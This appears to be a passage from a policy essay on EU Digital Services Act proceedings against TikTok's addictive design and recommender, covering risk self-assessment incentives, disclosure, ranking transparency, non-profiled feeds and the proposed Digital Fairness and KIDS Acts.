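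The Commission also found the safeguards weak because users can easily dismiss the time-management tools and parents need time and skill to set up the parental controls. It thinks TikTok needs to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender. The Commission has seen more evidence than the public has, including TikTok's internal data.

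The second set of findings, on 6 November 2026, concerns the "rabbit hole effect". In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission objects that the more users interact with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the full press release, in which the Commission explains that the system treats repeated views of weight-loss videos, for instance, as "positive signs of interest", so it can respond to a worried teenager and an enthusiastic one in the same way. As in February, the Commission found fault with both the assessment and the safeguards. It wants TikTok to change how the "For You" page works, according to Holt's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* (2026).

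TikTok rejects both sets of findings. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in February a TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's account "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge it by every available means. Bot Mutiny, citing The Record, reports that TikTok also disputes the November findings.

The Commission's findings are not yet final. IT-Online explains that TikTok may examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and that the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can rule that TikTok has broken the law and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Isola told Stokel-Walker that the process had taken a year or more in earlier cases. It is also unclear how much repetition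 the Commission would accept and which changes to the recommender would satisfy it.

Some critics think this is too slow. The German group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie argues that the Commission could already intervene. Its *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026) counts the November findings as the fifth preliminary set against TikTok and notes that the company has so far faced no far-reaching consequences. The advertising part of the case ended in December 2025 with binding commitments from TikTok, according to SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA*. Another part led to preliminary findings on minors' accounts in July 2026.

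### Mental health, not accuracy

Both sets of findings on the feed concern compulsive use and mental health. The Commission did not examine whether TikTok's users hold more false beliefs because of the feed, and a final decision against TikTok would not show that they do.

The reasoning behind the November findings could still apply to accuracy. The Commission treats a sequence of videos as a source of harm even when no single video breaks a rule. Similarly, the feed full of burglary reports can mislead people even though each report is true. If the final decision keeps this reasoning, regulators could ask platforms to assess whether a run of similar posts misleads people about elections or health. But they would need evidence that it does, and field experiments have found little.

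Reducing repetition in a feed might make users' beliefs more accurate or have no effect on them. Replacing half of a run of dieting videos with football videos would help someone who finds the dieting videos distressing, but it would not correct a false claim about calories that all the remaining dieting videos repeat. To improve accuracy, the feed would also have to vary the sources and arguments on each subject.

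### Why a company has reason to rate itself low

Slaughter and May describe the system as one of "self-incrimination". A company has to explain to the regulator why its product is dangerous and what it is doing to reduce the danger, then wait to hear whether that is enough. The company's income depends on the engagement that may be causing the danger.

When TikTok publishes a high residual risk rating, it admits that its safeguards have not worked well enough and exposes itself to demands for stronger ones. Lawyers in the hundreds of American cases against TikTok could also quote the rating. TikTok avoids these problems by publishing a low rating, unless someone shows that the rating is wrong.

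Enforcement can change this calculation if it is quick or likely enough. Suppose an effective redesign would cost a company 1% of its turnover each year, and a low rating lets it put off the redesign for three years until the regulator decides. The delay saves it 3% of a year's turnover. Even with the maximum fine of 6%, the company loses by waiting only if the chance of being fined is above 50%. If the regulator decided within a year, the company would lose by waiting if that chance were above about 17%. Companies also care about their reputation and may want to protect their users, so this is only part of their reasoning.

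Low ratings may result from bias rather than dishonesty. The teams that write the report probably know the safeguards well and have seen the effort behind them, while the harm is spread over millions of people they never meet. Ratings such as "Medium" have no published threshold, so a small bias is enough to change them.

Outsiders are meant to correct for this. Freshfields notes that an independent auditor checks each very large platform every year, but an auditor can only test a rating against a standard, and the law does not define "Medium". Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* reports that, according to the first official overview of systemic risks, the platforms' measures are proving effective. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the European Board's first report, argues that the Board needs to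 examine platforms' own assessments critically and draw on analyses by academics and civil society.

### What a useful disclosure would contain

Chapman and Steinberg want platforms to publish how many people use a safeguard, how well it works and what effect it has on particular groups. For dispersion, that could look like this, with invented figures:

| Question | Answer in the disclosure |
|---|---|
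| What is the harm, and who is at risk? | Runs of dieting videos shown to users aged 13 to 17 |
| How common is it now? | In March, 8% of them saw five or more in one day |
| How exposed are the worst affected? | The top 1% saw at least 30 in one day |
| What would a stronger safeguard do? | In a randomised test, a stricter setting cut the 8% to 5% |
| Why did the company not adopt it? | It reduced time on the app by 6%, and the limit was 5% |
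| What does the rating mean? | "Medium" covers anything from 2% to 10% |
| What is still unknown? | Whether these videos changed how users ate, felt or thought about food |

The row on the worst-affected people matters because the average can improve while a few people still see as much as before. The row on the rejected setting would show how the company weighed safety against engagement, which none of TikTok's four published ratings can show.

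To measure the full effect of dispersion, the company would have to switch it off for a random group of teenagers, which would be hard to defend. Comparing the current setting with a stricter one avoids this problem because nobody gets less protection than before. The comparison wouldn't show the total effect, but it would be enough to decide whether to tighten the setting, which is the company's next decision.

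To cover accuracy, the company would also have to ask both groups factual questions, such as how much weight people can safely lose in a month. The results could go into a notice for users, like the one sketched for the 2023 study of X. A residual risk rating alone is a poor basis for such a notice, because users can't tell from "Our residual risk is Medium" what might happen to them or how often.

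Outside researchers would need data to check the figures. AlgorithmWatch's *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024) called for more detailed and regular information on what platforms and regulators had already assessed, so that researchers could focus on the gaps. The Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok include one, issued in October 2025, on access to data.

### Would publishing the parameters help people game them?

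Platforms have a serious argument for keeping parts of their ranking secret. Publishers who know what the system rewards can produce it without making their posts any better. In X's published weights, for example, a copied link counts 20 and a like 0.5, so raising the predicted chance of a copied link from 0.1% to 0.5% adds 0.08 to a post's score. Gaining as much from likes would require raising the predicted chance of a like by 16 percentage points. A publisher who learns this has good reason to end every post by telling readers to copy the link before the post is deleted.

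But keeping ranking weights secret has not prevented gaming. Publishers and political parties learned what Facebook's 2018 ranking rewarded without the weights, by watching which posts did well. In Romania, the constitutional court annulled a presidential election after reports of influence operations on TikTok, which, unlike X, had not published its weights. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the Commission opened a separate case over possible "coordinated inauthentic manipulation" of TikTok's recommender. Secrecy may mostly hold back people with little intention of cheating, because well-funded campaigns can afford to post thousands of variations and see which ones spread, while small publishers and ordinary users can't.

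Publishing the weights also helps people notice bad incentives. Once X had published its weights, anyone could see how much it rewarded replies and question whether it should promote quarrels. The company can then change a weight that people exploit, but neither side keeps an advantage for long, and the company must keep the published weights up to date.

The risk depends on the kind of information disclosed. Exact rules for detecting spam or fake accounts help cheats and are of little use to readers, so platforms have good reason to withhold them. Article 27 requires platforms to disclose the main parameters and their rough importance, which are useful to readers and can mostly be discovered anyway. Dispersion settings fall in between. A publisher who knows that TikTok allows one dieting video in ten can't do much about what other people post, but might disguise a dieting video as a cookery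 one.

Figures on how the ranking affects users are the safest to publish. If TikTok reported that 8% of teenagers saw five or more dieting videos in a day, publishers could not use that figure to game the ranking. The risk of gaming is therefore a reason to withhold some of the ranking formula, but not its effects on users.

### Offering the other feed fairly

Article 38 lets users choose a feed that isn't based on profiling, but companies can make this option hard to find or tiresome to use. The European Data Protection Board, a body of the EU's privacy regulators, addresses this in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted on 17 September 2026. (The GDPR is the EU's data protection law.) Under the guidelines, platforms should present the options equally, avoid nudging people towards the profiled feed and honour their choice. While the non-profiled feed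 is on, platforms should stop collecting and processing personal data to profile the user.

Under this standard, an app could not offer the personalised feed through a large bright button and the other through a grey link, or return to the personalised feed each time it opened. The guidelines explain how regulators read existing law and do not create new duties, but companies that ignore them risk a dispute with those regulators.

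The ban on further profiling does more than change the order of posts. If a platform kept learning from users' behaviour while they were away from the personalised feed, that feed would be more precise when they returned. But a platform that stops profiling people may be less able to disclose how their feed has changed, though it might still be able to give them simple counts of what it showed them.

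Presenting feeds equally respects users' autonomy, but it doesn't help them choose the more accurate one. A chronological feed can contain more untrustworthy posts than an algorithmic one, so the platform would also have to provide evidence about each feed's effects before users could choose on that basis.

### The Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act

The Commission has also proposed two new laws, neither of which has been adopted yet. It published the Digital Fairness Act, a reform of consumer law, on 11 November 2026, five days after its findings on rabbit holes, and the KIDS Act, on children's online safety, earlier that autumn. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

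*The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) reports that Article 10 of the proposed law would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise distort their economic behaviour. The ban resembles a rule in the Digital Services Act but would apply to every trader with an online interface. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some widespread infringements. The rules would apply 12 months after the law enters into force, but Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions.

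Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and some interactions with AI. It would mostly require companies to let users turn these off. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves the work to users. The Commission had considered requiring companies to disable such features by default for everyone, but rejected this partly because it might disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in system. Respondents to such consultations are not a representative sample, and this figure excludes those who opposed any action.

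Domínguez de Olazábal expects companies to repeat what they did with cookie banners, when they made refusal so tedious that people blamed the law. A rule against manipulative interfaces could prevent the worst of this, but Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies might use the off switch to defend features that are already unlawful.

TikTok's figures support the criticism, because the only widely used screen-time tool in them was a reminder that the company had turned on by default. Defaults also need to be effective, and even that reminder could save only a limited amount of time. The best argument against turning autoplay off for everyone is that many people like it and may still want it on reflection. A company could address both concerns by asking each new user to choose, with neither option selected in advance.

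Even a perfect off switch for autoplay would not change the order of the videos. Users who have to tap before each video would still get the one the recommender picked. If it repeated a false claim from the previous three, the tap would give them only a brief chance to question the claim.
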